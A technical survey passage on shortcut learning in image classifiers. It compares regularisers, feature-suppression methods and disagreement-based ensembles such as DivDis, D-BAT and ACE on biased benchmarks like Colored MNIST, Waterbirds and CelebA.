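Colored MNIST is the easiest result to interpret because the researchers examined what the networks had learned. Colour agreed with the label for most of the training digits but for only 10% of the test digits. When the researchers removed the digits and left only the colour, the networks trained ordinarily and with spectral decoupling both scored 9.4%, so both had learned to use colour. Only the ordinary network was certain of its answers, so shape could outweigh colour in the penalised network once the digits were restored. A network trained with IRM scored 49.6% on colour alone, so it had learned to ignore colour.

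The researchers tuned all the methods on Colored MNIST using the test environment, and they warn that such access is not generally available. Their tuning led them to switch the penalty on at step 450, when the ordinary network also began to overfit, so they suggest that developers might be able to find the right step without test data. The final model would still have been hard to choose from the training data, because it got only 70.0% of the training labels right, fewer than a rule based on colour alone.

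On CelebA the researchers used the version with class-specific targets and chose its four settings to maximise worst-group accuracy. Average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. Group DRO, which uses group labels, did better on the worst group, with 87.8%. The settings were λ = 0.088 and γ = 0.44 for people who aren't blond, and λ = 0.012 and γ = 2.5 for blond people. If we apply these to the signed logit, as the formula is written, the logits balance at about −1.55 for people who aren't blond and +4.0 for blond people. This asymmetry favours the blond class, which is smaller and includes the worst group, so part of the improvement may come from correcting the class imbalance.

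The cutout result has similar weaknesses. Pohjonen and colleagues tested on images in which every cancerous sample had missing squares and no benign sample did, the reverse of the training pattern. Spectral decoupling closed about two thirds of the gap to a control model that scored 87.5% after training with squares missing from every image. But the simple penalty gave no improvement. Only the version with four settings worked, and it was tuned extensively on the test set. Small changes to those settings significantly reduced its accuracy.

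For their other prostate experiments, Pohjonen and colleagues used the simple penalty with λ = 0.01, chosen on validation data. On slides from another medical centre, it raised accuracy by 9.5 percentage points over weight decay. It also raised accuracy by up to 12.4 points when they blurred the test images. These are useful gains, but the experiments tested robustness to changes in image quality, staining and medical centre, and had no known cue that matched the training labels and then reversed. A test in *Gradient Starvation* also lacked such a cue. It used small, deliberately harmful changes to CIFAR-10 images, and the penalty raised accuracy from 30.1% to 67.7%.

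Spectral decoupling did less well on chest radiographs. Pohjonen and colleagues first trained COVID-19 detectors on a collection whose positive and negative patients came from the same medical centres. They then added 114,227 negative radiographs from a single centre in Spain, which made the source of an image a strong clue to its label, although the original negative patients still provided counterexamples. On an external test set, the area under the ROC curve (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) fell by 0.065 with weight decay and 0.067 with spectral decoupling. The paper is inconsistent about which method scored higher overall, but the two drops are almost equal, and the researchers conclude that the penalty did not prevent shortcut learning.

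### Results without counterexamples

Teney and colleagues tested spectral decoupling on their four-block collages, in which every block predicts the training label perfectly. They trained 32 models and reported the best one on each test set, a generous way to measure success:

| Block that still predicts the label | Ordinary training | Spectral decoupling | A model trained with only this block informative |
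|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 99.7% | 99.1% | 99.7% |
| House number | 50.0% | 49.8% | 89.7% |
| Clothing | 51.2% | 50.7% | 77.4% |
| Car or truck | 50.1% | 49.9% | 68.7% |

Guessing would give 50%. The penalised models relied on the digit as completely as the ordinary ones, although the last column shows that the same small network could have learned any of the other blocks. The collages combine different digits, clothes and vehicles, so the relative strength of the cues varied between training images. This variation may be necessary for decoupling to work, but it was not enough here. One likely reason is that the digits were so easy to classify that a network could give nearly every collage the same margin using the digit alone.

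On the Biased Action Recognition photographs, Teney and colleagues found a small improvement. Averaged over 64 models, accuracy in unfamiliar places rose from 62.0% to 64.3%. The best single model improved from 64.9% to 67.0%, and the combination of all 64 improved from 63.1% to 65.2%. They chose the penalty's strength on the test set because they found no other reliable way to do it, so some of the 2.3-point average gain may come from that choice.

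The collages and the action photographs also tested different abilities. The collage models learned directly from pixels, while for the action photographs the researchers trained only a small classifier on the output of a fixed, pretrained image network. That output probably already contained information about people and their poses, so the penalty only had to change how much weight the classifier gave it. The penalty helped a little with the action photographs but did nothing for the collages, where the models had to learn the harder features themselves.

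In *Continual Feature Selection*, Lesort (2022) studied a case between the two groups. A network learned ten tasks in sequence, each requiring it to separate five CIFAR-10 classes from the other five. In the most biased version, every training image contained a small coloured square whose colour indicated the right answer. The colours changed between tasks, so each task was fully biased but no single colour rule worked for all of them. The network also saw stored examples from earlier tasks.

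Replaying the stored examples with spectral decoupling did somewhat better than replaying them without it, but results varied a lot and average accuracy stayed below 70%, compared with 96.73% for a model trained on images without squares. The test images had no squares, so a network that had learned other cues as well as the squares should have done well on them. When Lesort put squares on 75% or fewer of the images, ordinary training, with or without stored examples, did best.

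### Large margins as the cause

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, offer another explanation for why the penalty can work. When a linear model can separate the classes, gradient descent on cross-entropy moves towards the max-margin solution, which is the weights with the smallest norm that give every training example a margin of at least 1, though individual examples can have much larger margins. They argue that this preference for the max-margin solution makes the model use a shortcut even when the intended feature predicts every label.

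They demonstrate it with the following data, where the label y is +1 or −1 and z is the shortcut:

input = [B × z, y, random noise]

In the main experiment B was 10, so the shortcut was ten times as large as the intended feature. The shortcut agreed with the label in 90% of cases, which left about 100 counterexamples among the 1,000 training examples. The researchers trained a linear model on these examples, each with 300 inputs. The model got every training label right, but it scored below 40% on new data in which the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. It had used the shortcut for the majority and the random noise to memorise the counterexamples, even though it had fewer weights than training examples.

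Puli and colleagues also proved that the max-margin solution relies more on the shortcut than on the intended feature when fewer than a tenth of the examples are counterexamples, the noise has enough dimensions for the model to memorise them, and the shortcut is large enough. Accuracy on new counterexamples is then no better than chance.

A model that uses only the intended feature can give all examples the same margin. A model that uses the shortcut tends to have larger margins on bias-aligned examples than on counterexamples. The researchers therefore propose four losses that discourage margins from growing beyond a certain point, which they call margin control:

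| Loss | Formula | Effect of a large margin |
|---|---|---|
| σ-damp | log(1 + e^(−d)), with d = m × (1 − sigmoid(m/T)) | the loss is lowest at m = 1.278T and rises beyond it |
| σ-stitch | the usual loss up to m = u, then log(1 + e^(−(2u − m))) | the loss starts to rise at m = u |
| marg-log | log(1 + e^(−m)) + λ log(1 + logit²) | the penalty grows slowly |
| Spectral decoupling | log(1 + e^(−m)) + λ × logit² | the penalty grows with the square of the margin |

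All four improved on ordinary training in the artificial task, and spectral decoupling reached 100% accuracy on the reversed test data. The researchers point out that the theory in *Gradient Starvation* doesn't cover this case. Its theorem assumes that different examples are almost unrelated inputs, but here many pairs share both the large shortcut value and the label. Equal margins can explain the success without that assumption. The two explanations overlap, since the decoupled equation also leads to equal margins.

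Puli and colleagues went on to test three standard benchmarks, all of which have counterexamples in training. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over two runs:

| Benchmark | Data used to choose settings | Ordinary training | Just Train Twice | Spectral decoupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | with group labels | 70.8% | 71.7% | 80.5% |
| CelebA | with group labels | 72.8% | 75.2% | 81.4% |
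| CivilComments | with group labels | 60.1% | 69.9% | 69.9% |
| Waterbirds | class labels only | 69.1% | 71.7% | 78.7% |
| CelebA | class labels only | 57.5% | 53.3% | 70.3% |
| CivilComments | class labels only | 60.7% | 53.4% | 67.8% |

The lower half of the table is the stronger evidence for the method, because developers would not need to know the bias attribute to get these results. But the validation data still contained counterexamples to the bias, so a model that ignored the bias could score higher. If every validation example carried the bias, the validation score would no longer distinguish that model from one that relied on the bias.

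On CelebA, the penalty raised worst-group accuracy by 43 points in *Gradient Starvation*, but by 9 points in Puli and colleagues' experiments when group labels were available for tuning. The gain was smaller mainly because ordinary training did much better. They had tuned its learning rate and weight decay, and some combinations differed by more than 20 points. They suggest that high values of both keep margins from growing and so imitate margin control. Spectral decoupling and the other three losses were less sensitive to these settings.

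The proof that equal margins lead to the intended feature also depends on counterexamples. It assumes more training examples than inputs, so random noise can't help to give them all exactly the same margin. Let w be the contribution of the intended feature to the margin, c the contribution of the shortcut on bias-aligned examples, and b the common margin. Then

bias-aligned examples: w + c = b

counterexamples: w − c = b

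Together the two equations give c = 0 and w = b, so the model ignores the shortcut. A fully biased set gives only the first equation, which holds however b is divided between the two cues. If the linear model starts from zero and the shortcut is ten times as large as the other cue, gradient descent splits the margin 100:1 in favour of the shortcut. With a common margin of 1.63, a new counterexample then gets a margin of about −1.60.

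## Other ways to make one model use harder features

Spectral decoupling limits how confident a model can become, but it doesn't determine which features the model uses. Other methods act on the features more directly, either by pushing the model to use more of them at once or by pushing it away from those that are easy to learn. The second approach helps only if the intended feature is one of the harder ones.

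These two aims have different effects on counterexamples. Suppose the animal's shape contributes s to the margin, and the background contributes b when it agrees with the label. A cat on a plain grey background then has a margin of s, and a cat in a garden has a margin of s − b:

| What the model uses | s | b | Cat on grey | Cat in a garden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly background | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | −4 |
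| Both cues equally | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Shape only | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

All three models label the cat on grey correctly, but only the shape model does so for the cat in the garden. The model that uses both cues equally can only guess on the garden picture. Removing the easy cue from the test pictures is therefore a much milder test than reversing it, and several published successes come from the milder test.

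### Generic regularisers on the collages

*Evading the Simplicity Bias* tried several standard regularisers on its fully biased four-block collages. Dropout, which switches off random units at each training step, reached 53% to 55% accuracy on the three harder blocks (house numbers, clothing and vehicles). Chance is 50%, and models trained on collages where only one of these blocks was informative scored between 68.7% and 89.7%.

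Networks trained with two other regularisers performed no better than chance. One regulariser penalised the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, and the other penalised the norm of the gradient. Both discourage outputs that change sharply when the input changes slightly. They do little to discourage reliance on the digit, because a bright digit on a black background changes many pixels strongly, so a network can use it to separate the classes without being very sensitive to any one pixel.

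Dropout may do so little because networks store the easy feature in many units. Addepalli, Nasery and colleagues (2022), in *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, counted these units in a small network trained on coloured digits. Of the 32 units that fed its last layer, 26 closely tracked the colour and four tracked the shape. If dropout switches off each unit with a probability of one half, the chance of switching off all 26 colour units in the same step is about one in 67 million.

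### Recovering the features from the output

Addepalli and colleagues proved that such copies distort the last layer. In their example, two cues each equal the label (+1 or −1) plus random noise between −0.5 and 0.5, so both always have the right sign. The network passes on d copies of the first cue and one copy of the second. The max-margin classifier gives every copy a weight of 2/(d + 1). With five copies of the first cue, that cue has a total weight of 1.67 and the second has 0.33.

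Their remedy, the feature reconstruction regulariser, adds a penalty when a second small model can't recover the features from the network's output:

loss = cross-entropy + λ × ‖f(x) − φWᵀf(x)‖

Here f(x) is the list of features, W holds the weights of the last layer, and φ is a matrix used to rebuild the features from the output. The output has far fewer numbers than f(x). φ can rebuild all copies of a feature from a single number in the output, but a feature missing from the output causes a large reconstruction error.

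In the example with five copies, reconstructing the first cue from the max-margin output gives a mean squared error of 0.005, and reconstructing the second gives 0.114. If both cues have the same total weight, both errors are 0.042, so penalizing the larger error leads to equal weights. This works without counterexamples because the noise makes the two cues vary separately within each class. But with equal weights, a counterexample whose two cues are equally strong lands on the decision boundary.

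Training has three stages:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way.
2. Freeze the features, and train a new last layer W together with φ on the penalised loss.
3. Freeze W and φ, and train the earlier layers on the penalised loss.

Freezing the last layer in stage 3 prevents the network from lowering the penalty by reducing all its features to copies of the digit, which are easy to rebuild.

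The main test used a fully biased set with ten classes, in which each digit always accompanied the same class of CIFAR-10 photograph. To measure what the model had learned from the photographs, the researchers replaced the features of the digit with their average over all digits:

| Training | Accuracy from the photograph |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.9% |
| New last layer, cross-entropy only | 52.7% |
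| New last layer, with reconstruction | 59.1% |
| Same, then earlier layers with cross-entropy only | 63.7% |
| Same, then earlier layers with reconstruction | 68.1% |
| From the start with randomised digits | 88.5% |

The method closed a little under half of the gap between ordinary training and the last row. It also improved the features. A new last layer trained on pairs with randomised digits scored 65.1% with the features from ordinary training and 77.4% with those from the full method.

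These figures depend on two favourable choices. First, the model had a separate network for each half of the image, so its design encoded where the two cues were. This may be why even ordinary training scored 51.9%, compared with 10% for guessing. Second, the average digit is neutral, like the grey background, so the test doesn't show which cue the model follows when the two conflict. The penalty itself requires no knowledge of the bias. The description of this experiment omits how the researchers chose λ, although for their two-cue example they used validation data that resembled the test data.

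On the coloured digits, the second stage raised accuracy with random colours from 59.1% to 64.9%, but this dataset was not fully biased, because the two colour ranges overlapped.

### Sensitivity to every part of the input

*Removing Bias in Multi-modal Classifiers* (Gat, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) divides the input into parts, called modalities, and penalises a model that ignores any of them. For example, a coloured digit has a colour part and a grey-scale shape part, and a question about a picture has a text part and an image part.

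The method adds random noise to one part of a training example x to get a disturbed version z. It then measures how far the model's prediction moves:

f(z) = cross-entropy between the prediction for z and the prediction for x

If the model ignores that part, f is the same for every z. The functional entropy measures how much f varies, and it is zero only if f is constant:

Ent(f) = E[f log f] − E[f] × log E[f]

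This quantity is hard to estimate from samples, so Gat and colleagues use an upper limit for it, which for noise with a variance of 1 is

Ent(f) ≤ ½ × E[‖∇f‖² / f]

They call the expectation on the right the functional Fisher information, I. The training loss contains its reciprocal for every part:

loss = cross-entropy + λ × (1/I for colour + 1/I for shape)

If I is 10 for colour and 0.01 for shape, the two reciprocals add up to 100.1. If both values are 1, they add up to 2. The reciprocal therefore heavily penalises a model for ignoring a part. Raising an upper limit on the entropy doesn't guarantee that the entropy rises. A model can also be sensitive to shape without using it correctly, so the method still depends on the cross-entropy to make that sensitivity useful.

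On coloured digits, the penalty raised accuracy on grey-scale images from 41.1% to 96.2%, close to the 98.5% of a network trained on grey-scale images. The training colours varied randomly around an average colour for each digit, so the training set may not have been fully biased. The test also removed colour instead of reversing it.

Ordinary training reached 98.3% on the grey-scale images at its best point, then fell to 41.1% by the end. The network evidently learned the shapes first and later came to rely on colour. Stopping training at the best point would have worked as well as the penalty, but finding that point requires images like those in the test set.

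The experiment with dogs and cats is stronger evidence. The training set had only bright dogs and dark cats, and the test set had only dark dogs and bright cats, so every training image carried the bias and every test image contradicted it. Accuracy rose from 79.2% to 94.7%. With the two sets swapped, it rose from 65.5% to 88.1%.

It is unclear why the penalty worked so well here. The researchers treated the whole image as one part, so they gave the method no information about the bias, but this also left it no separate brightness and shape to balance. Even without the penalty, brightness didn't mislead the model very much, since ordinary training already got most of the counterexamples right. The paper gives the strength of the penalty, λ = 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, but no rule for choosing it. If the researchers used the reversed images to choose it, some of the gain came from counterexamples.

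### Splitting the image before there are labels

Self-supervised learning trains a network on unlabelled images, usually by making it produce similar representations for two altered versions of the same image. A classifier then learns the labelled task from the frozen representation. Farndale, Henderson and colleagues (2025) found in *Divide and Conquer Self-Supervised Learning for High-Content Imaging* that this training can also neglect harder features, and proposed SpliCER to prevent it.

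SpliCER splits each image into components, such as the channels of a microscope image or a region and its surroundings, and additional networks process these components. The main network processes the whole image, and each chunk of its output has to match the output for one component. This gives a component with subtle features its own share of the representation. The user must know how to divide the image, but not which component has the harder features.

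On MNIST/CIFAR pairs, the reported accuracies are 64% for the standard method, 68.4% for SpliCER and 72.6% for training on the vehicles alone. The 68.4% comes from a version of SpliCER that used only the vehicle half as a component. With both halves, SpliCER scored 66.8%. The paper's much larger gains, from 57% to 81% with one loss function and from 55% to 85% with another, were on a different task, distinguishing types of T cell in microscope images.

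The MNIST/CIFAR figures describe the representation, because the researchers trained the final classifier on pairs with randomised digits, which include counterexamples to the bias. When they trained it on the fully biased pairs instead, the classifier used the digit even though the representation contained the vehicle features, and the version that had scored 68.4% fell to 51.5% on randomised digits, about the same as guessing.

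A cruder variant did better in that situation. Farndale and colleagues matched the whole representation to the vehicle half, without chunks, which removed much of the network's information about the digits. A classifier trained on the fully biased pairs then scored 67.5% when the digits were randomised. Discarding the digit works, but someone has to know that it is unwanted, and a classifier given more features can still choose the easy one. Tuning is unlikely to explain these differences, because the researchers used standard loss-function settings and the same training settings for every method.

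### Making early layers forget

The feature sieve, the method of Tiwari and Shenoy, suppresses features that a small classifier can read from an early or middle layer of the network. It relies on the observation that easy features tend to appear in early layers, while harder ones take more layers to compute. Training alternates between two steps:

1. The main network learns the task as usual. A small auxiliary classifier learns to predict the label from the output of one of the earlier layers, but its training doesn't change the main network.
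2. After every 10 to 90 batches, the program freezes the auxiliary classifier and changes the layers before it so that its predictions become useless.

The second step minimises a forgetting loss, which is lowest when the auxiliary classifier gives all n classes the same probability:

forgetting loss = −(1/n) × (log p₁ + … + log pₙ)

With two classes, the forgetting loss is 1.97 if the classifier gives one class a probability of 98% and 0.69 if it gives each class 50%. The method can be used without knowing what the easy feature is or where it appears in the image. What counts as easy depends on settings such as the position and depth of the auxiliary classifier, the strength of the forgetting loss and the number of batches between forgetting steps.

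Tiwari and Shenoy tested the sieve on two fully biased sets, red and green digits and MNIST/CIFAR pairs. They chose the settings with validation images in which one of the two cues was random, and repeated this for the other cue. The table gives accuracy on test images that keep only the named cue informative:

| Training | Shape of coloured digit | Colour | Vehicle in pair | Digit in pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
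| Ordinary, tuned for the harder cue | 57.0% | 92.2% | 58.1% | 100% |
| Sieve, tuned for the harder cue | 99.5% | 58.1% | 62.4% | 48.9% |
| Sieve, tuned for the easier cue | 52.4% | 99.6% | 47.2% | 99.8% |

On coloured digits, the sieve made the network rely almost entirely on shape instead of colour. On the pairs, it made the network forget the digit but improved vehicle recognition by only about four points, less than the standard deviation between runs. Making a network forget the easy feature can therefore push it to learn the harder one, but doesn't guarantee that it will. In both cases, the sieve was tuned on validation images that included counterexamples to the bias, so the tuning used information that the training set lacked.

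A harder test used the Biased Action Recognition photographs, whose training set has no counterexamples. When the researchers tuned the sieve on a fifth of the training images, accuracy in unfamiliar places was 65.8%, compared with 35.3% for ordinary training. When they tuned both methods on a fifth of the test images, the figures were 72.1% and 51.9%.

The 30-point gain in the first comparison depends on an unusually weak baseline. On this benchmark, ordinary training scored 63.2% in Han and colleagues' tests and averaged 62.0% in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*. The setups differ, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that much of the gain could come from better ordinary training. The sieve's results table also lists 60.9% for ordinary training starting from a self-supervised network.

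The search range may explain why validation images without counterexamples could select a useful amount of forgetting. The lowest strength the researchers considered for the forgetting loss was 0.1, so every version suppressed easily readable features to some degree. The method therefore already preferred harder features, and the validation images only adjusted how strongly.

### Learning a different activation function

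A neural network applies a simple function, its activation function, to the output of each unit. The most common one is ReLU, and earlier work had linked it to the preference for simple features. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, replaced it with functions learned for a particular dataset. Each function consists of straight segments between about 50 points, whose heights are adjustable. The search has an inner and an outer loop:

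1. The inner loop starts with random weights and trains the network while the activation function stays fixed.
2. The outer loop measures the loss on validation data and adjusts the heights of the points to lower it.
3. The process repeats with new random weights, so that the function doesn't become specialised to one network.

The researchers then train a fresh network with the finished function. Only the activation function carries over from the search.

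They tried this on ten-class collages that paired a digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph. In the training images, either half was enough to predict the label. A small ReLU network relied on the digit and scored about 10% on the photographs, which is chance. They then learned one function using validation images in which only the photograph was informative, and another using images in which only the digit was. Each function shifted the network towards the half that was informative in its validation images, although the training images were the same.

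Accuracy on the photographs was still lower than that of a model trained with the photograph as the only cue. With enough training, the network also went back to relying mainly on the digit, so the result depended on stopping early. Teney and colleagues kept the version with the best validation accuracy, so they used counterexamples to choose both the activation function and the stopping point. The search itself needed no description of the bias, because the choice of validation images already identified the half the network was meant to use.

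The same paper shows that a preference for complex features isn't a general improvement. On four standard image-classification datasets, the learned functions were hardly better than ReLU, and a search that started from ReLU arrived at a smooth variant already in common use.

### Finding the direction of the bias

Another approach is to find the direction in the network's features that represents the background, and then suppress it. *BiasFlow* (Deng, Lin and Yang, 2026) estimates such a direction from the average features of examples with each value of the attribute:

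direction = (average for indoor pictures − average for outdoor pictures) ÷ length of this difference

Suppose the features are a background cue of ±3 and a shape cue of ±1. If cats and dogs are equally common indoors and outdoors, the indoor average is (3, 0) and the outdoor average is (−3, 0), so the direction between them contains only the background. In the fully biased set, every indoor picture shows a cat and every outdoor picture shows a dog. The averages are then (3, 1) and (−3, −1), and their difference is also the difference between the average cat and the average dog, so removing that direction would remove the average difference between the animals too.

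Deng and colleagues warn that the estimate mixes the attribute with the class whenever the two are correlated. A few counterexamples hardly change this. If 1% of each animal's pictures have the unusual background, the indoor average is still (3, 0.98).

Their training penalty avoids this mixing by comparing pictures within a class. The average cat indoors is (3, 1) and the average cat outdoors is (−3, 1), so the difference, (6, 0), contains only the background. This comparison requires background labels and at least some pictures of cats outdoors. If a combination never occurs, the program skips it. In the fully biased set it would skip both classes, and the penalty would have no effect. When attribute and label coincide throughout the training set, the direction of the bias would have to be estimated from other pictures, such as rooms and gardens without animals.

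### When the easy feature is the intended one

Methods that avoid easy features can make a good model worse. Suppose a model has to tell ripe tomatoes from unripe ones, and in the training photographs all the ripe ones are in shops and all the unripe ones are still on the plant. The intended feature, colour, is easier to learn than the bias attribute, the setting. Ordinary training would probably learn the colour, but a feature sieve might remove it and leave the network to rely on the setting.

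The damage can be large. When the label for the coloured digits is meant to describe colour, ordinary training scores 92.2%, while the sieve tuned for shape scores 58.1%, even though its settings worked very well for that task. Tiwari and Shenoy acknowledge that a simple feature may be the right one, so they use validation data to choose how much to suppress.

No regulariser that uses only the model and the training set can be right for both tasks, for the same reason that one procedure can't serve both the animal laboratory and the scene laboratory. When an easy rule and a hard rule have the same training loss, the penalty determines which one the model learns. A different λ or penalty changes the learned rule for both tasks at once. A model that uses both features equally doesn't solve this either, because it can only guess when the cues conflict, whichever cue is intended.

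Makers who know that the intended feature is harder to learn than the bias attribute have information that the labels lack, and a method such as the sieve can use it. But a dataset may contain several unintended cues of different difficulty. With the radiographs that DeGrave and colleagues studied, a network that can no longer use the side markers may learn to use the height of the patient's shoulders before it learns any signs of disease.

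## Training several models that disagree

The makers can train several models that all fit the training photographs but use different features, then pick one with information from outside the training set. This avoids the trade-off between the two laboratories, because both can run the same procedure and get the same pair of models. One laboratory then keeps the shape model and the other keeps the background model.

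The difficulty is making the models differ, and training the same network several times from different random weights isn't enough. On Waterbirds-CC, Lee and colleagues trained two networks independently and kept the better one, which had a worst-group accuracy of only 36.0%.

### Penalising similar gradients

Teney and colleagues train the models together and penalise them for responding to the same parts of the input. A model's gradient at a photograph x lists how much its top score changes when each input changes slightly. The similarity of two models at x is the dot product of their gradients:

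δ₁₂(x) = ∇g₁(x) · ∇g₂(x)

The training loss adds up these similarities over all pairs of models and all training examples:

loss = (cross-entropy of every model) + λ × (sum of δ)

Suppose every photograph has a background cue and a shape cue, both equal to the label (+1 or −1), and two linear models each reach a margin of 5. The gradient of a linear model's logit is simply its list of weights:

| Model 1 | Model 2 | Dot product |
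|---|---|---|
| 5, 0 | 5, 0 | 25 |
| 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5, 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 5, 0 | 0, 5 | 0 |

All three pairs fit the training set equally well, but the penalty is lowest for the last one. The dot product can also be negative. The weights (6, −1) and (−1, 6) give −12, and the second of these models still classifies a cat in a garden correctly.

The gradients matter because they determine how a model scores inputs slightly different from the training photographs. Near a training photograph, a model's score is roughly its score on that photograph plus the change in the input multiplied by the gradient. Cross-entropy makes the models' scores on the training photographs similar, and the penalty makes their gradients differ.

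On the four-block collages, this worked where spectral decoupling and dropout had largely failed. The table again gives the accuracy of the best model on each test set, in per cent:

| Models trained together | Handwritten digit | House number | Clothing | Car or truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 97.3 | 82.1 | 59.6 | 55.8 |
| 32 | 95.6 | 81.8 | 69.2 | 61.1 |
| 96 | 95.8 | 84.7 | 71.7 | 61.7 |
| Upper bound (only this block informative) | 99.7 | 89.7 | 77.4 | 68.7 |

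Guessing gives 50% accuracy, so on the three harder blocks the 96 models achieved between 63% and 87% of the possible improvement over guessing. Most models specialised in one block. In a set of 32, for example, the model that was best at house numbers scored about 51% on both digits and vehicles.

Training the models at the same time was important. When Teney and colleagues trained them one after another, each new model relied on another pixel of the digit, never on a different block.

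The success depended on small images and separate networks. Lee and colleagues' own version of the method, with 16 models, did at least as well as the published one on the original 16-by-16-pixel collages. On 32-by-32-pixel collages, it scored 99.8% on digits but between 49.6% and 52.0% on the other blocks. The published method also fell to chance on those blocks when the models shared their early layers. On Waterbirds-CC, two models trained with the penalty reached a worst-group accuracy of 33.4%, no better than two trained independently, although the method normally uses far more models.

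On the Biased Action Recognition photographs, training several models did little better than penalizing a single model. The best of 64 models scored 67.1% in unfamiliar places, compared with 67.0% for spectral decoupling. Teney and colleagues tuned both penalties on the test images.

### Disagreeing on unlabelled photographs

Two models that fit a fully biased training set give the same answers on it, but their answers on target data can differ. Suppose developers collect 1,000 new photographs, which don't need labels, from the place where they will use the classifier, and some show cats outdoors or dogs indoors. Two models that classify by background agree on all 1,000, but a model that classifies by shape and one that classifies by background disagree on exactly these counterexamples. Several methods therefore train models to classify the training photographs correctly and to disagree with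 each other on the new ones.

The mix rate is the share of target photographs on which the candidate features disagree. If 100 of the 1,000 photographs are counterexamples, the mix rate is 0.1.

DivDis, the method of Lee and colleagues, trains one network with several output layers, called heads, and tries to make the heads' answers statistically independent. Knowing one head's answer should then give no information about the other's. The loss is the mutual information between the answers:

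I = sum over a and b of p(a, b) × log [p(a, b) ÷ (p(a) × p(b))]

Here p(a, b) is the share of target photographs for which the first head predicts a and the second predicts b. A head that always predicts "cat" is also independent of the other head, so an optional second term keeps each head's proportions of cat and dog predictions close to preset values.

Lee and colleagues chose independence because two heads that always give opposite answers may be using the same feature, one of them in reverse. If both answers are equally common, the mutual information reaches its maximum of 0.69 nats whether the heads always agree or always disagree.

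D-BAT, which *Agree to Disagree* (2022) introduced, asks for more disagreement. It trains separate networks in sequence, starting with ordinary training, and penalises each later network for agreeing with the earlier ones on the target photographs:

loss = average of −log [p₁(cat) × p₂(dog) + p₁(dog) × p₂(cat)]

The expression in square brackets is the probability that the two networks disagree if each draws its answer at random from its own probabilities. The loss approaches zero only if they confidently disagree on every photograph.

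### ACE on 1,000 photographs

ACE, the method of Daniels and colleagues, makes the heads disagree only on the photographs they already dispute most. The user sets a lower bound for the mix rate. With 1,000 target photographs and a bound of 0.1, the method assumes at least 100 counterexamples. By default it divides them equally between the two possible disagreements, so there are 50 photographs in each disagreement group. Each round of training has four steps:

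1. For every photograph, the program calculates the probability that the first head answers "cat" and the second "dog". Partway through training, the heads might give a cat in a garden "cat" probabilities of 0.60 and 0.45, so this probability is 0.60 × 0.55 = 0.33. For an indoor cat with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.93, it is 0.95 × 0.07 = 0.07. The program does the same for "dog" and "cat".
2. It selects the 50 photographs with the highest probability for each kind of disagreement.
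3. It treats those disagreements as if they were correct labels. If it selects the garden cat for the first group, the loss on it is −log 0.60 − log 0.55 = 1.11. Reducing this loss moves the first head towards "cat" and the second towards "dog".
4. It adds the average loss in each group to the ordinary loss on the labelled training photographs, updates the network and ranks the photographs again.

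The other 900 photographs don't affect the disagreement loss in that round. In practice, the program ranks the photographs within each small batch, and the bound rises gradually from zero during training.

An equal split can be badly wrong. In CelebA-CC, about 98% of the disagreements are women who aren't blond and 2% are blond men. At a mix rate of 0.1, 1,000 portraits would include about two blond men, but the default target would be 50. Daniels and colleagues use a variant for such data that selects the 100 most disputed cases, regardless of the kind of disagreement.

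### The mix rate each method assumes

A disagreement loss should be lowest for the pair of models that the makers want. The table gives the loss for a shape model and a background model that both assign a probability of 98% to their answers. Both animals and both backgrounds are equally common, and the logarithms are natural. The three losses have different scales, so the figures are comparable only within a column:

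| Mix rate | Counterexamples in 1,000 photographs | DivDis | D-BAT | ACE with a bound of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.53 | 3.24 | 7.86 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.30 | 2.92 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 0 | 1.64 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.53 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

DivDis assumes a mix rate of 0.5 in this balanced example. If the actual rate is 0.1, the heads can lower the DivDis loss by disagreeing on about 400 more photographs, even though animal and background agree in all of them. D-BAT assumes a mix rate of 1, meaning that every target photograph is a counterexample. ACE assumes only a lower bound on how common each kind of disagreement is.

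The best mix rate for DivDis changes when the classes are unequal. If 90% of the target photographs show cats, 90% are indoors, and the two features are independent, a model that detects cats and a model that detects indoor scenes disagree on 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the photographs.

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, worked out what happens when the assumption is wrong. Their example uses points in a square. The intended rule separates left from right, the unintended rule separates top from bottom, and the training points lie only in the two quarters where the rules agree. The first model uses the unintended rule, and the second must have a straight boundary:

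| Mix rate of the unlabelled points | Second model with D-BAT | Second model with DivDis, trained in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the intended rule | a diagonal boundary |
| 0.5 | the unintended rule in reverse | the intended rule |

The diagonal boundary gives both cues equal weight and classifies half of the counterexamples correctly. The reversed rule is worse because it misclassifies even the training points. D-BAT learns this rule because the penalty for agreeing with the first model outweighs the training loss.

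Benoit and colleagues found the same pattern in MNIST/CIFAR pairs, where accuracy fell by up to 30 points as the mix rate moved away from each method's best value. Tuning the strength of the penalty or training more models didn't make up for the loss. The differences were smaller on CelebA-CC. These are average test accuracies for the best model in each set:

| Mix rate | D-BAT | DivDis, trained in sequence |
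|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.6% | 84.8% |
| 0.5 | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| 0 | 74.6% | 73.2% |

On these portraits, choosing the less suitable of the two methods lowered accuracy by at most about three points, while a lack of counterexamples in the unlabelled data lowered it by at least ten. On the MNIST/CIFAR pairs, accuracy fell to chance as the mix rate approached zero. When the target data are as biased as the training data, two models can disagree on an example only if at least one of them predicts a label that matches neither cue.

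### Results on fully biased sets

When the unlabelled data do contain counterexamples, the gains can be large. Lee and colleagues report the following worst-group accuracies for DivDis with two heads. They made several fully biased versions of CelebA, using different pairs of attributes:

| Label and bias attribute | Ordinary training | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-CC: bird and background | 7.0% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
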